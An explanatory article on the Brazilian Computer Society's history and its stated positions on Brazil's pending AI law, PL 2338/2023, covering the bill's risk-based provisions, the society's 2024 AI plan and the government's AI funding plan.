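# The Brazilian Computer Society (SBC) and its positions on Brazil's AI regulation

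## The Brazilian Computer Society and the AI bills before Congress

The Brazilian Computer Society (Sociedade Brasileira de Computação, SBC) is Brazil's main scientific society for computing. It was founded on 24 July 1978 and is a non-profit association of students, teachers, researchers and professionals, with its head office in Porto Alegre. Brazil's Congress has been working towards a general law on artificial intelligence since 2019 but has not yet passed one, and the SBC is one of many groups that have tried to influence it. The main bill, PL 2338/2023 (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, or bill), passed the Senate in December 2024 and then went to the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies.

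The society grew out of two academic seminars, SEMISH, on software and hardware, and SECOMU, on computing in universities. Teachers from the main computing departments began meeting at them in the early 1970s to discuss the direction of Brazilian research. According to *A evolução da formação do profissional em computação na pós-graduação*, a history of graduate training in the field, the idea of a national society came up when both seminars met in Porto Alegre in 1978.

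SBC's *Relatório Anual 2025-2026* (2025) counts 6,826 members in 2026, 10.3% more than a year earlier, and 56,123 people who have ever belonged. Rio Grande do Sul, where SBC has its head office, has more members (908) than the far more populous São Paulo (850). Men outnumber women 4,749 to 1,945. In a presentation of its work, SBC (2024) called itself the largest computing society in Latin America.

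Thais Batista, of the Federal University of Rio Grande do Norte, is president for 2025–2027, and Cristiano Maciel, of the Federal University of Mato Grosso, is vice-president. Both have held office since 2023. Thirteen directors serve under them, and there is an extra directorate for information technology. All of these officers come from universities, colleges or federal institutes, although the society's members also include people from industry. The society also has a council, which had ten members according to Macêdo (2022), then president, and 25 regional secretariats, whose secretaries appoint representatives at universities in their area.

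SBC took in R$10.3 million in 2025, including R$5.1 million from sponsorship, R$3.8 million from event registrations and R$1.2 million from annual dues. Most of this income is tied to events. The society counted 78 of them between July 2025 and June 2026, with about 13,000 participants. Its annual congress draws more than 1,800 people. The society also runs several journals and an open-access digital library, SBC OpenLib, with over 35,000 publications. Submissions to its best-known journal, the *Journal of the Brazilian Computer Society*, recently rose from about 20 to about 40 a month.

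The SBC has been involved in policy from early on. Its mission statement includes keeping a permanent watch on government policy that affects computing, to secure the country's "technological emancipation". In the 1990s its leaders fought to keep computing professionals and firms from being required to join a professional council, an early dispute over how far the state should regulate the field. Most of its policy work is less visible. The society nominates experts to official committees and to the board of RNP, the national research and education network. It sits on the advisory committee for the federal digital government strategy, and it took part in the 2025 public security test of Brazil's voting machines. It also lobbies the research funding agencies, most recently to update the list of subfields they use to classify computing research, and issues technical opinions on bills.

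### The special commissions and their AI conferences

Much of the society's expertise is in its 30 special commissions (*comissões especiais*). Each one is a standing community of members who work in the same established area of computing, such as databases, robotics or software engineering. The members elect a coordinator to lead it, sometimes with a deputy and a steering committee, at an assembly during the commission's main conference. Any active SBC member can join a commission's mailing list. The commissions fall under five broad areas, and some belong to more than one.

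Under this arrangement, the society's presidency does not pick the commissions' leaders. A paper by a commission, or by some of its members, is therefore not automatically an SBC position.

Three commissions cover AI. One is for artificial intelligence as a whole. Another is for natural language processing, the branch concerned with text and speech. The third is for computational intelligence, an older label for neural networks, evolutionary algorithms and fuzzy logic. As Paes, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Plano de Inteligência Artificial da Sociedade Brasileira de Computação*, explain, the three jointly organise yearly events:

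- BRACIS, the Brazilian Conference on Intelligent Systems, is the main research conference, with an international programme and papers in English.
- ENIAC, the national meeting on artificial and computational intelligence, is aimed more at the domestic community and takes papers in Portuguese as well.
- STIL is the symposium on language technology, and a natural home for work on Portuguese.

They also hold KDMiLe, a symposium on data mining and machine learning, with the database commission. The SBC drew on these same people for an AI plan in 2024. Three of the plan's nine authors signed for the AI commissions, one for each, and the other six signed for the society itself.

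### From PL 5051/2019 to the Chamber of Deputies

The first bills were short. PL 5051/2019, from Senator Styvenson Valentim, consisted mainly of principles, plus a rule that automated decision systems may only assist a human decision-maker. PL 21/2020, from Deputy Eduardo Bismarck, also set out broad principles and left most of the detail to each sector's regulators. The Chamber passed it in September 2021 and sent it to the Senate, where Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo had already introduced a third bill, PL 872/2021.

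In early 2022 the Senate appointed a commission of eighteen jurists, led by Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, to merge the Chamber's bill with the other two texts. In December 2022 the commission delivered a much more ambitious draft, with individual rights, risk classes, duties for companies and a supervisory authority. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it as PL 2338/2023 in May 2023.

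A temporary Senate committee on AI, the CTIA, took over in August 2023. It held hearings, and its rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, rewrote the bill several times. Senators made some large changes late in the process, such as dropping the systems that recommend content on social networks from the list of high-risk uses. The committee approved the text on 5 December 2024, and the full Senate approved it on 10 December.

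In the Chamber, the bill went to a special committee, which began work in May 2025. Its chair is Luísa Canziani, who was rapporteur for PL 21/2020. Its rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, writes the version that deputies vote on.

By June 2026 that version was still not ready. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reported that on 9 June the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. Motta gave three reasons: Ribeiro had not finished his report, overdue business was blocking the Chamber's agenda, and the deputies needed to talk to the Senate first. Talks with the Senate matter because PL 2338/2023 began there. Any amendments by the Chamber go back to the senators, who have the final word and could reject changes they had not agreed to.

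In mid-July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would wait until after the October elections, and that companies would meanwhile have to meet the electoral court's strict rules for the 2026 campaign. In late August, PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026), published in Ribeiro's home state of Paraíba, still named him as rapporteur. On 1 October, Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) described the bill as under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it. Narrower bills have also continued to appear, including PL 846/2026, on the governance of AI in the public sector.

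The AI bill was still before the Chamber on 5 November, after the elections, according to *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026). The technology bill whose passage Motta celebrated on 3 December is a separate measure on competition in digital markets (Câmara dos Deputados, *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*). If the AI bill does not pass by the end of the year, it will go to the newly elected Chamber in February 2027, because the Chamber's rules do not let bills from the Senate lapse when a legislature ends.

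### How the Senate's text works

What follows describes the December 2024 version of the bill, which the Chamber may still change. Its regulation is risk-based. Duties grow with the harm that a use of AI could cause, so the same model could be regulated lightly in one product and heavily in another.

The text before Brazil's National Congress covers any machine-based system that infers from data how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It excludes private, non-economic use, systems solely for national defence, services that only store or carry data, and research and testing before a product reaches the market. It divides responsibility among three kinds of "agent". The developer builds or commissions the system, the distributor makes it available to others, and the deployer (*aplicador*), such as a bank that buys a chatbot, uses it in its own name or for its own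 benefit.

Some uses of AI are banned. Nobody may build or use AI to induce people to behave in ways that harm their own or others' health, safety or fundamental rights, or to exploit people's vulnerabilities to the same end. The bans also cover using AI to judge, from a person's traits or past behaviour, how likely they are to commit a crime or other offence. The remaining bans cover systems that help produce child sexual abuse material, social scoring by public authorities, autonomous weapons, and real-time remote biometric identification in public places. The biometric ban has wide exceptions for the police, including searching for missing people and capturing fugitives.

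Next comes a list of high-risk uses. It includes:

- safety components of critical infrastructure such as water and electricity;
- decisions about access to education, and about hiring, promoting and dismissing workers;
- eligibility for essential services and the ranking of emergency calls;
- aids to medical diagnosis, to judges and to criminal investigators;
- self-driving vehicles, emotion recognition and border control.

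The authorities can add to the list later. AI systems on neither list carry only light duties, though separate rules cover general-purpose and generative models that could pose what the bill calls systemic risk.

The jurists' draft required every supplier to carry out a preliminary assessment to classify a system before putting it on the market. The Senate made this assessment optional. Under article 12, an agent "may" assess its own system in advance, and one that does can expect some credit if the authorities later consider a penalty, and perhaps priority treatment in conformity checks. A sector regulator can ask for the assessment, and the central authority can reclassify a system after hearing the company. This means less work for small firms, but it also means that the authorities may first learn of a wrongly classified system when someone complains.

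One form of assessment, the algorithmic impact assessment, remains compulsory for high-risk systems. It covers the system's effects on fundamental rights and the measures that would prevent, reduce or reverse the harm. The developer or deployer that brings the system into use must carry it out, according to its role in the chain.

The bill assigns supervision to a network, the National System for Regulation and Governance of Artificial Intelligence (SIA), rather than to a new agency. The ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, coordinates the network and covers activities that have no regulator. Existing regulators, such as the central bank for finance, remain in charge of their own sectors.

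If a retailer buys software from a small Brazilian company to rank job applicants, the software company is the developer and the retailer is the deployer. No exemption applies, because the software is a commercial product in use.

The first step is to check the bans, which do not cover ordinary ranking of CVs. But if the product also had a module that used a personality test to predict which applicants would steal from the till, that module would, on a plain reading, be assessing traits to estimate the risk of crime. It would then be illegal however accurate it was.

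Without the module, the product is high-risk because candidate screening is on the list. Skipping the optional preliminary assessment does not change that. Someone must carry out the impact assessment, and the two companies must document how the system works, keep records of its results, test it and act against discriminatory bias. The bill's definition of indirect discrimination covers seemingly neutral criteria that put a group at an unlawful or abusive disadvantage. A preference for applicants without employment gaps could do this to women who have taken time off to raise children, even if the software has no data on applicants' sex.

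A rejected applicant is entitled to know that she was dealing with an automated system and to receive a free explanation of the result in simple language. She can contest the decision and ask for a human to review it. How much these rights help her will depend on later regulation. The explanation must respect trade secrets, and the authority will set the deadlines, taking the company's size into account. The general requirement of human supervision does not apply where supervision is demonstrably impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but the company must then put other effective measures in place. If the applicant does not get a remedy from the company, she can go to the authorities or to court, alone or as part of a collective action.

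The ANPD would probably be the supervisor, since recruitment, unlike banking, has no regulator of its own. It could issue a warning, impose a fine, publicise the violation or suspend the system. Fines are capped at R$50 million per violation, and a private company's fine also cannot exceed 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil in the previous year. A software company with revenue of R$20 million would risk at most R$400,000. The retailer's limit would be 2% until revenue reaches R$2.5 billion and R$50 million above that. The largest companies therefore face the smallest fines in proportion to their size, and a suspension could well cost them more.

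## What the society has asked of an AI law

The SBC said plainly in its 2024 AI plan that it wants Brazil to have an AI law, but it has said much less about what the law's articles should contain. Its full case is spread across three sources of unequal weight. The plan is an official SBC document. In October 2023, a former vice-president gave short testimony to the Senate on behalf of the society's president. A 2022 issue of the SBC's magazine also covers the subject, but it consists mostly of signed articles that express their authors' own views.

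### The working group and the magazine

The society set up a working group on AI regulation around mid-2021, when PL 21/2020 was before the Chamber of Deputies. A year later, Raimundo Macêdo, then the society's president, wrote that the group was discussing regulation with various parts of society. His editorial appeared in *Ética e Regulação na Inteligência Artificial* (2022), an issue of the society's magazine, *Computação Brasil*, on the subject. He did not name the group's members or report any conclusions, and none of the issue's articles appears under the group's name.

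André Carlos Ponce de Leon Ferreira de Carvalho, a machine-learning researcher at the University of São Paulo (USP) and then the SBC's vice-president, wrote the introduction. He was also involved in almost every later stage. In 2022 he saw two difficulties for lawmakers. AI has many applications, which differ in risk and autonomy, and a law has to reduce those risks and assign responsibility while still supporting science and new products. Carvalho did not endorse any of the three bills then in the Senate. He attributed much of the public's unease about AI to scientists like himself, who had found it hard to explain clearly what the technology can and cannot do.

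The articles that follow his introduction do not present a common position. Fabio Cozman, a former coordinator of the society's special commission on AI, wrote one with two USP colleagues from law and political science. They thought it almost impossible to write a single general AI law, because legislation is costly, slow to amend and too blunt for AI's many uses. They preferred to choose a regulatory model for each sector. Banks could largely regulate themselves, since they depend on their customers' trust. For robotics and neural networks, the state and companies would make and enforce the rules together. Only a few sensitive fields, such as military AI and civil aviation, clearly needed their own laws.

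Marlo Souza, who works on language technology, was more favourable to legislation. He cited the European Union's proposal to sort AI systems by type of risk, and argued that anyone subject to an algorithmic decision should know about it and know which of their data the system uses. Several of these ideas ended up in PL 2338/2023, though the same issue of Computação Brasil also carried an argument against a general law of that kind.

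Claudia Bauzer Medeiros, president of the SBC from 2003 to 2006, said the society itself should advise legislators. She also wanted it to study AI ethics with other scientific societies and to educate its members and the public.

### The FGV note and the jurists' commission

Carvalho, the society's vice-president, had already given some advice of this kind, though not in the society's name. In 2021 a research centre on the judiciary at the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a private university and think tank, published a technical note on PL 21/2020. He was one of its nine signatories. Two of the others, the law scholars Fernanda Bragança and Renata Braga, described the note in Computação Brasil as the work of specialists in digital law.

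The note's position was close to the approach the Senate later took. According to Bragança and Braga, the signatories saw a worldwide trend towards basing the degree of legal intervention on whether a system's risk is low, medium or high, with more detailed requirements for high-risk systems. The version of PL 21/2020 that the Chamber passed included this idea only in very general terms.

Bragança and Braga also criticised the makeup of the Senate's commission of jurists, which was drafting the law. The commission had heard technology specialists at its public hearings, but none of its members had a technical background or worked with AI in the public service. A computing society was well placed to help fill that gap, but it is unclear whether the SBC contributed. Senado Federal's *Nota Informativa* (2022), a draft summary of the 102 documents that the commission received, opens with an overview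 of the main arguments. The overview includes the FGV centre's objection that PL 21/2020 did not clearly set out responsibilities or fix any penalties. It does not mention the SBC, but it names only some of the contributors, so the society may still have sent something.

### Ten minutes before the Senate committee

The clearest case of the SBC addressing Congress on AI came on 19 October 2023, at a hearing of the CTIA, the temporary Senate committee on AI. The hearing covered how to define AI, which rights it affects and what types of system exist. Carvalho represented Thais Batista, the society's president. He was by then director of USP's Institute of Mathematical and Computer Sciences and no longer an officer of the SBC. He spoke by video link and had up to ten minutes.

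Carvalho began by saying he would take a different angle and talk about the opportunities that regulation should not inhibit, according to the transcript in Senado Federal's *7ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023). He then spent nearly all his time on markets, money and people.

He told the senators that the world market for AI could reach US$2.5 trillion in 2032. Latin America and the Middle East together had 14.26% of it in 2022. Brazil did not appear in his ranking of countries by AI investment or in the one for private investment, which included Argentina. Foreign employers were hiring away new graduates and even university teachers. Brazil trained slightly fewer AI specialists than the Netherlands, which has less than a tenth of Brazil's population.

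Carvalho warned the senators that Brazil's share of top AI specialists was high only because it had so few specialists in total. In a Chinese count of AI specialists in 2017, 6.5% of Brazil's ranked among the world's best, against 5.4% of China's and 18.1% of those in the United States. USP came fifth among the world's universities for top specialists that year, with about 60 people, but he did not think that 60 people at one university were enough for a whole country. In the global AI index he showed, as it stood in 2023, Brazil was 35th overall and 21st for talent. He considered the talent ranking far below what Brazil could achieve, although it was ahead of Austria, Norway and Italy.

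He spent about a sentence on the law itself, saying that Brazil needed regulation to prevent abuses and should also use the moment to create opportunities for itself. He did not name any article of PL 2338/2023 that he would keep, change or remove.

Carvalho's testimony does not show that regulation would harm Brazilian AI. Brazil had no AI law in 2023, so such a law cannot explain why it ranked 35th. Carvalho may have meant that a small, poorly funded field would find new duties harder to bear than a large one, but he did not develop the point. He closed by warning that if nothing else changed, Brazil would have excellent AI regulation and no strong AI of its own. This implies that regulation is not enough, which is different from saying it is harmful. A senator could accept all his figures and still vote for a strict law, provided that it came with money for research and training.

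Other speakers that morning addressed the bill's wording. Gustavo Zaniboni, of an association for the public governance of personal data, objected that the bill's definition of AI was too loose to apply, that it recognised only two kinds of company in a long supply chain (the Senate's final text has three kinds of agent), and that it risked treating all biometrics as dangerous, including the fingerprint or face check that unlocks a phone. A computing society is well placed to make technical criticisms like these. Nina da Hora, who also comes from computing, said it was disinformation to claim that the proposed regulation could paralyse scientific and technological development.

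Eduardo Gomes, the committee's rapporteur, thanked Carvalho for showing the need for investment and the opportunity to train talent. Gomes already agreed with Carvalho on the general principle, saying his own conversations had convinced him that Brazil needed a "living law" able to regulate without impeding.

### The regulatory part of the 2024 plan

The SBC AI plan can most reasonably be treated as the society's position. Batista wrote its preface, and its conclusion presents the contents as the SBC's proposals. Carvalho led the committee that drafted it, together with Teresa Ludermir of the Federal University of Pernambuco. Regulation takes up only a small part of its 15 pages, mainly in a chapter on ethical and socially responsible AI. Paes and colleagues mention in passing that the Senate was still considering its bill at the time, but they don't give the bill's number or comment on its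 provisions.

The society's first concern is that regulation should not hold back the development of AI. It says ethical and social risks should guide the rules, but companies need legal certainty (*segurança jurídica*), so that they know in advance what the law allows. The plan also recommends that lawmakers consult specialists and professionals in the field so that the law does not restrict innovation. It does not mention that specialists could also help make the protections work.

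Because AI changes quickly, the SBC wants the law to be flexible enough to be revised periodically. It does not say how often, or whether Congress or a regulator should revise it. A regulator can update a list of high-risk uses in months, whereas Congress can take years.

The plan also warns against duplicated regulation but gives no example. Lucas Borges de Carvalho, of the data protection authority (ANPD), had raised one at the 2023 hearing. He pointed out that article 20 of the LGPD, the data protection law, already gives people the right to a review of automated decisions that use their personal data. PL 2338/2023 contained overlapping but more detailed rules, and its penalties closely resembled those of the LGPD. Carvalho feared that the two laws could conflict. For instance, a company that rejects a job applicant by algorithm could face two sets of requirements for handling one complaint.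 The ANPD enforces the LGPD and would also supervise recruitment under the AI bill, which would help, but the two texts would still have to be consistent.

In the chapter on Brazilian companies, Paes and colleagues add that start-ups face complex regulatory barriers. They want to simplify existing rules and create a specific legal framework for AI, which they call crucial for balancing innovation and data protection. They do not identify which rules are barriers, so it is hard to judge how much simplifying them would change.

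### Audits and tests

The plan is more demanding about the AI systems themselves. It calls for them to perform uniformly across different populations, and proposes checking this through audits of algorithms and tests on public databases that reflect Brazil's diversity.

Overall accuracy can hide a serious failure when one group makes up only a small part of the test data. Suppose a system for detecting an eye disease is tested on 900 patients from one population and 100 from another, and is right for 96% of the first group and 70% of the second. Its overall accuracy is 93.4%, which looks good if a developer reports only that figure. The failure is easy to see when both groups are well represented in the test set and the results for each are reported separately. Fernando Malerbi, of the Brazilian Diabetes Society, had made a similar request at the 2023 hearing, calling for proof that a medical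 algorithm works in a population other than the one it was developed on.

A system that ranks job applicants could be equally accurate for men and women and still recommend far fewer women, if the past hiring decisions it learned from favoured men. Whether that is fair depends on the measure of fairness, and the plan does not choose one. It does recommend evaluating the fairness, accountability and transparency of the decisions a system recommends, as well as how well the system predicts or describes.

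The plan also gives little detail about audits. It calls for mechanisms to audit and monitor AI models so that they are open to scrutiny, but leaves out who would carry out the audits, what access auditors would have to the model and its data, and what would happen to a system that failed. A very light law might accommodate audits that companies commission for their own use, but audits that a public authority can order need legal powers, staff and probably sanctions.

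### A minimal law first, a robust one later

The SBC sets out its demands in stages. In the short term it wants a "minimal" regulation of AI that allows innovation with legal certainty. In the medium term it wants a "robust" regulatory framework, along with better technical methods for building systems responsibly. The plan's overall target is 2030, but the individual stages have no dates. As of December 2026, Brazil has not completed the first stage.

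The two adjectives can both apply if Congress quickly passes a few basic rules, watches how they work, and builds on them once regulators and companies have some experience. This is reasonable for a technology that changes every few months, and it would avoid writing detailed duties for systems that may soon be obsolete.

The plan promises legal certainty at the first stage, but a company that designs its product around a minimal law, knowing that a robust one is on the way, cannot be sure that the product will still comply in a few years. The plan could have dealt with this by saying which duties would come later, or by proposing that the basic duties stay fixed while regulators update the details, but it does neither. It also does not assign the audits and fairness tests, the most substantial protections it proposes, to a stage. The minimal law would not be very minimal if it included them,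 but leaving them for the robust law would mean Brazil goes without them until Congress legislates again.

"Minimal" is also ambiguous. It could mean either a short list of principles, as in PL 21/2020, or binding rules for a few dangerous uses and none for the rest. Supporters of very different bills could therefore quote the plan in their favour.

The Senate's text of December 2024 is hard to place on this scale. Its bans, compulsory impact assessments for high-risk systems and fines make it look much more like the plan's second stage. But it also suits the first stage in that it exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, puts only light duties on most systems, and lets the authorities extend the high-risk list without a new law. The optional preliminary assessment fits the concern in the plan about holding back innovation but not its call for scrutiny, and one cannot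 tell from the plan which of the two the society would put first.

### Does the society support risk classes?

The plan does not explicitly call for risk-based regulation. It refers to ethical and social risks in general, and stresses that AI systems should be transparent "above all in critical applications". This implies that some uses deserve more care than others, which is the idea behind risk-based regulation. But the plan does not define a critical application, sort uses into classes, or propose to ban any. A law without risk classes could satisfy it, for example by requiring transparency everywhere and leaving each sector's regulator to demand more where lives or rights are at stake.

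The nearest thing to an endorsement is in an annex on research, where Paes and colleagues regret that Brazil has been slow to align itself with regulatory initiatives abroad. They name the EU's AI Act, which sorts systems by risk, and the technical standards of the international bodies ISO and IEC. They argue that standards and regulatory procedures are important for building trustworthy AI and can help Brazilian companies meet expectations in foreign markets. This argument that regulation can be good for business is somewhat at odds with the concern in the main text that regulation will get in the way. It also falls well short of supporting the European system of classes in particular.

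Carvalho, one of the plan's two lead authors, signed the FGV note, which suggests that he favoured grading legal duties by risk in 2021. But the plan has nine authors and takes no position on the question, so it would be a stretch to attribute his view to it.

### Since the Senate vote

A limited search found no SBC technical note on PL 2338/2023, no SBC assessment of the text the Senate passed, and no SBC statement from 2025 or 2026 on the Chamber's work on the bill. Some of these may exist, since the society does issue technical opinions on bills. Other bodies have published their views, including CGI.br, Brazil's internet steering committee, which set out its contributions in a technical note. It has also asked the Chamber to leave enough time between the rapporteur's new version and the final vote.

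Data Privacy Brasil (2025) counted the speakers at the Chamber's 2025 hearings, from the second hearing onwards. The technical and scientific community made up 15% of them, compared with 33.1% for the private sector, 27.7% for government and 21.6% for civil society.

One of them was Virgílio Almeida, a computer scientist at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, who appeared on 16 September 2025. *Informação Técnica* (Carneiro and Fernandes, 2025), a summary of the hearing written for the Chamber, reports that he called the bill's definition of AI problematic and imprecise. He also wanted the Chamber to reconsider the term "AI agents", because the industry now uses it for autonomous software, while the bill uses it for the companies and people responsible for a system. He recommended periodic audits for bias in public uses of AI, and a way for researchers to examine samples of the training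 data behind language models used in Brazil. The call for audits matches the SBC's plan, and his other proposals are more specific than anything in that plan. Almeida was listed as a professor emeritus of his university, so these proposals are his own.

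## The society's programme for research, training and computing power

Most of the SBC's 2024 AI plan is about people, laboratories, computers and companies. A law can ban a bad AI system or make its owner explain it, but it cannot supply a better one. The plan justifies this part of its programme by warning that if Brazil does not take the lead in developing AI for its own priorities, it will be at the mercy of other countries and its sovereignty will suffer. Carvalho had ended his Senate testimony with a similar point.

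Paes and colleagues begin with the shortage of AI specialists, which Carvalho had also described to the senators. They link it to ineffective systems, uncompetitive companies and risks to users' safety and privacy. The plan does not mention that regulators need these specialists too. An authority that wants to audit a hiring algorithm needs someone who can analyse how it works, and it will have to compete with banks and foreign companies to hire that person.

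In its most concrete example, the plan calls for Brazil to urgently develop AI for the languages spoken in the country, so that they do not fall behind others. The case is much stronger for Brazil's indigenous languages than for Portuguese, because most of them have too few speakers to interest a large company. The worry seems overstated for Portuguese, since a market of more than 200 million people gives foreign companies good reason to handle it well.

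Even if Brazil carried out the whole programme, it would still have to import GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, for the planned research computers. Paes and colleagues also accept that money is limited. They suggest giving priority to fields where the science ministry already supports research centres, such as farming, health and cybersecurity, and to work in which Brazilian groups are already competitive. Their "sovereignty" is best read as a matter of degree, with Brazil having enough skill to build some systems itself and to judge the ones it buys.

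### Specialists, developers and users

The plan divides the people Brazil needs into three groups. Specialists know the foundations of the field and its latest research well enough to invent new methods. Developers, who may be researchers from other fields such as biology, know the basics and apply existing methods to new problems. Users work with the finished tools, but under the plan they should also ask for new ones and help design them, because they know the job. In a hospital, a specialist might work out how to train a model on very few patient records, and a developer might turn that method into an alarm for sepsis. A nurse using the alarm might be the first to notice that it goes off for the wrong patients.

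To get more specialists and developers, the plan proposes more courses at every level, financial and career incentives, partnerships between universities and companies, and affirmative action for under-represented groups. It would also offer new PhDs a grant with a settling-in allowance if they stay in Brazil. The grant may not keep many of them in the country, since, according to the plan, scholarships have fallen behind what the job market pays.

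For users, the goal is AI literacy. The first step is to train teachers in schools and universities who can then train others. The plan aims for at least half of the population to be literate in AI in the medium term, and everyone in the long term. Half of Brazil is more than 100 million people, most of them adults who have left school, so teachers alone will not reach them. The plan also sets no standard for literacy, which could mean knowing that a chatbot can invent a source or being able to check its answer. The training chapter's indicators cover PhDs, specialists, courses, partnerships, public money and the diversity of the workforce, but not the number of literate people, so the country could miss this target without anyone noticing.

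The plan includes ethics in both general literacy and specialist training. Students would learn what AI systems can and cannot do, and what the law requires, including the principles of the LGPD. The emphasis on limits is sensible because a lot of harm comes from trusting a system with a task it cannot do rather than from bad intentions.

Teaching matters even more because the society has long opposed a compulsory professional council, the kind of body that can bar a doctor from practising. Without one, developers who ignore what they were taught about bias may have to answer to an employer or a court, but they cannot lose a licence.

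### Laboratories and shared computers

Brazil started AI research early, holding its first AI conference shortly after the first European and American ones. Yet Paes and colleagues find that few Brazilians publish at the largest international conferences, partly because fees and flights are expensive. They add that many graduate students study part-time because scholarships pay so little, and then struggle to meet deadlines. They also report that graduate programmes favour journal articles to satisfy CAPES, the federal agency that evaluates them, although much of the leading work in AI appears at conferences. The plan mostly proposes travel funds, mentoring and grants for visits abroad. Changing how CAPES weighs conference papers might do as much good for less money.

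The plan is more positive about Brazil's applied AI research centres, which the science ministry, the São Paulo research foundation FAPESP, CGI.br and partner companies fund. The funders first planned eight centres and later twelve. The plan lists six, plus a national AI institute approved in 2023. It calls for more, covering subjects such as education, Brazilian languages and basic science, and its indicator is having centres for every field of knowledge in every region. It also says the existing centres get far less money than similar ones abroad, even in some smaller countries. On a limited budget, more centres would mean less money for each, and the plan does not say which aim takes priority.

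The society's case for shared computing is the most carefully argued part of its programme. Most research groups cannot afford the latest GPUs. Groups that can, usually with public money, end up with machines that become obsolete within a few years and may stand idle for much of that time. Ten groups that each need eight GPUs for ten weeks a year would have to buy 80 if they bought separately, and these would be idle about four-fifths of the time. If the groups shared GPUs and spread their work evenly over the year, 16 would be enough. In practice they would need more, because researchers tend to want the machines just before the same conference deadlines, but still far fewer than 80.

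Researchers would apply with a short project description and a plan for using the machines. The plan is modelled on Santos Dumont, a supercomputer run mainly by the National Laboratory for Scientific Computing (LNCC), but calls for something larger, under a consortium of government and universities. It leaves open whether to build one national centre, build several regional ones, or link the machines that universities already own. Linking existing machines would probably be the cheapest option and would suit many small experiments, but it would be much less useful for training a large model, which needs many similar chips with very fast connections between them.

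### Companies and the wider field

Few Brazilian companies sell AI that can compete internationally. Paes and colleagues blame a lack of finance, computing power and skilled staff, along with weak links to universities. Start-ups also lack experienced mentors, and investors see them as risky in a volatile economy. The plan proposes incubators, special visas for foreign technology workers, credit guarantees and venture funds that combine public and private money. State research foundations could also fund start-ups directly.

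The plan would measure success partly by the number of start-ups created, patents licensed, and acquisitions and strategic partnerships completed. Counting acquisitions fits badly with the argument about sovereignty, because a foreign company's purchase of a Brazilian start-up would count towards the target even if the buyer moved the engineers abroad.

Another chapter covers plans to bring AI researchers together with people from other fields through joint events and projects and interdisciplinary training. The SBC would be the starting point for this network. It has a good claim to the role, since it says it has more AI researchers and developers than any other body in Brazil. But it also has an interest in the outcome, because many of the grants, conferences and machines in the plan would go to its own members. The proposals may still be sound, but a government would want to see costs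 and priorities before adopting them.

The plan's chapters on training, research, companies and the wider field don't specify any sums of money. The plan's only firm dates are the overall target of 2030 and a deadline of three months after adoption for drawing up a schedule. Most chapters list indicators, but the conclusion leaves the government to decide which ones to use and who will check them.

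### The government's own plans

The federal government already had an AI strategy, the EBIA of 2021. It described a worldwide race for leadership in AI, driven by growing computing power and rising interest from companies and policymakers. In *Governança da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, Hungria (2025) treats the EBIA, PL 2338/2023 and the PBIA, the government's later AI plan, as three documents that together shape how Brazil governs AI.

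Unlike the SBC's plan, the PBIA has a budget. President Lula asked the National Science and Technology Council for a plan in early 2024, and the council presented the PBIA at a national conference that began in late July. The SBC's plan dates from the same year and has much in common with it. The similarity is weak evidence that either influenced the other, since researchers almost everywhere ask for scholarships, research centres and computers.

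Luis Fernandes, then acting science minister, told senators on 22 October 2025 that the PBIA has 54 actions and provides for about R$23 billion between 2024 and 2028 (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2025). The table compares its main areas with the SBC's proposals. A further R$435 million goes to applications that were already under way.

| Area | SBC AI plan | PBIA budget |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and AI development | More research centres, shared computers | R$5.79 billion |
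| Training | AI literacy for half the population, then all | R$1.15 billion |
| Public services | Better data in public systems | R$1.76 billion |
| Companies | Incubators, venture funds, credit guarantees | R$13.79 billion |
| Regulation | A minimal law, then a robust one | R$103 million for technical support |

The PBIA allocates 60% of its money to companies and 5% to training, whereas the SBC's plan puts training first. These figures somewhat exaggerate the gap, because part of the money for companies is credit they must repay. Around two-thirds of the PBIA's total comes from the FNDCT, the national science fund. Fernandes said the PBIA would not exist if Congress had not barred the government from freezing the fund's money. The PBIA makes no recommendations on what the AI law should contain, and some of its support for regulation was on hold until Congress passed one.

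By October 2025, Finep, the federal innovation agency, had lent R$4.5 billion to 596 company projects, and the development bank BNDES had lent R$1.2 billion to 12 larger ones. Together, these loans make up about 41% of the budget for companies. Some of this activity may not be new, as Fernandes said that some of the ministry's programmes were already running AI projects before the plan.

The sums for science were much smaller. CNPq, the main federal research funding agency, had spent R$125 million on AI research, and R$98 million was going to nine national institutes. The government had also held a first AI olympiad and put R$100 million into connecting public databases. Connecting the databases only partly addresses the complaint in the SBC's plan that public bodies record health and other data carelessly, because it does not correct bad records.

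The largest item for researchers is a R$1.9 billion supercomputer, which Fernandes expected to rank among the five most powerful in the world. In October 2025 the government had only started the process of buying it. In May 2026 an SBC working group described the lack of specialised hardware as a bottleneck, so researchers were evidently still waiting for much of the promised computing power.

### Data centres and the REDATA scheme

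The same working group considered private data centres as another possible source of computing power. The government wants to attract them with REDATA, a scheme that suspends federal taxes on their equipment. It introduced the scheme in 2025 through a provisional measure, which takes effect at once but lapses unless Congress approves it. Congress never voted on the measure, and the government's leader in the Chamber reintroduced the scheme as PL 278/2026.

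The SBC was enthusiastic about sustainable data centres but worried about the damage they could do, and asked six researchers for recommendations. Fabio Kon of USP coordinated the group, which also included Altigran Soares da Silva, who co-wrote the AI plan. *Relatório do Grupo de Trabalho da SBC sobre Políticas de Incentivos*, by Santos, Silva and colleagues, welcomes incentive policies for such data centres, provided that the detailed rules are strict. The group describes the report as its own position and a contribution to the debate, not a definitive view, and invites people who disagree to publish their own analyses. The report therefore carries less weight than the AI plan as a statement of the society's views.

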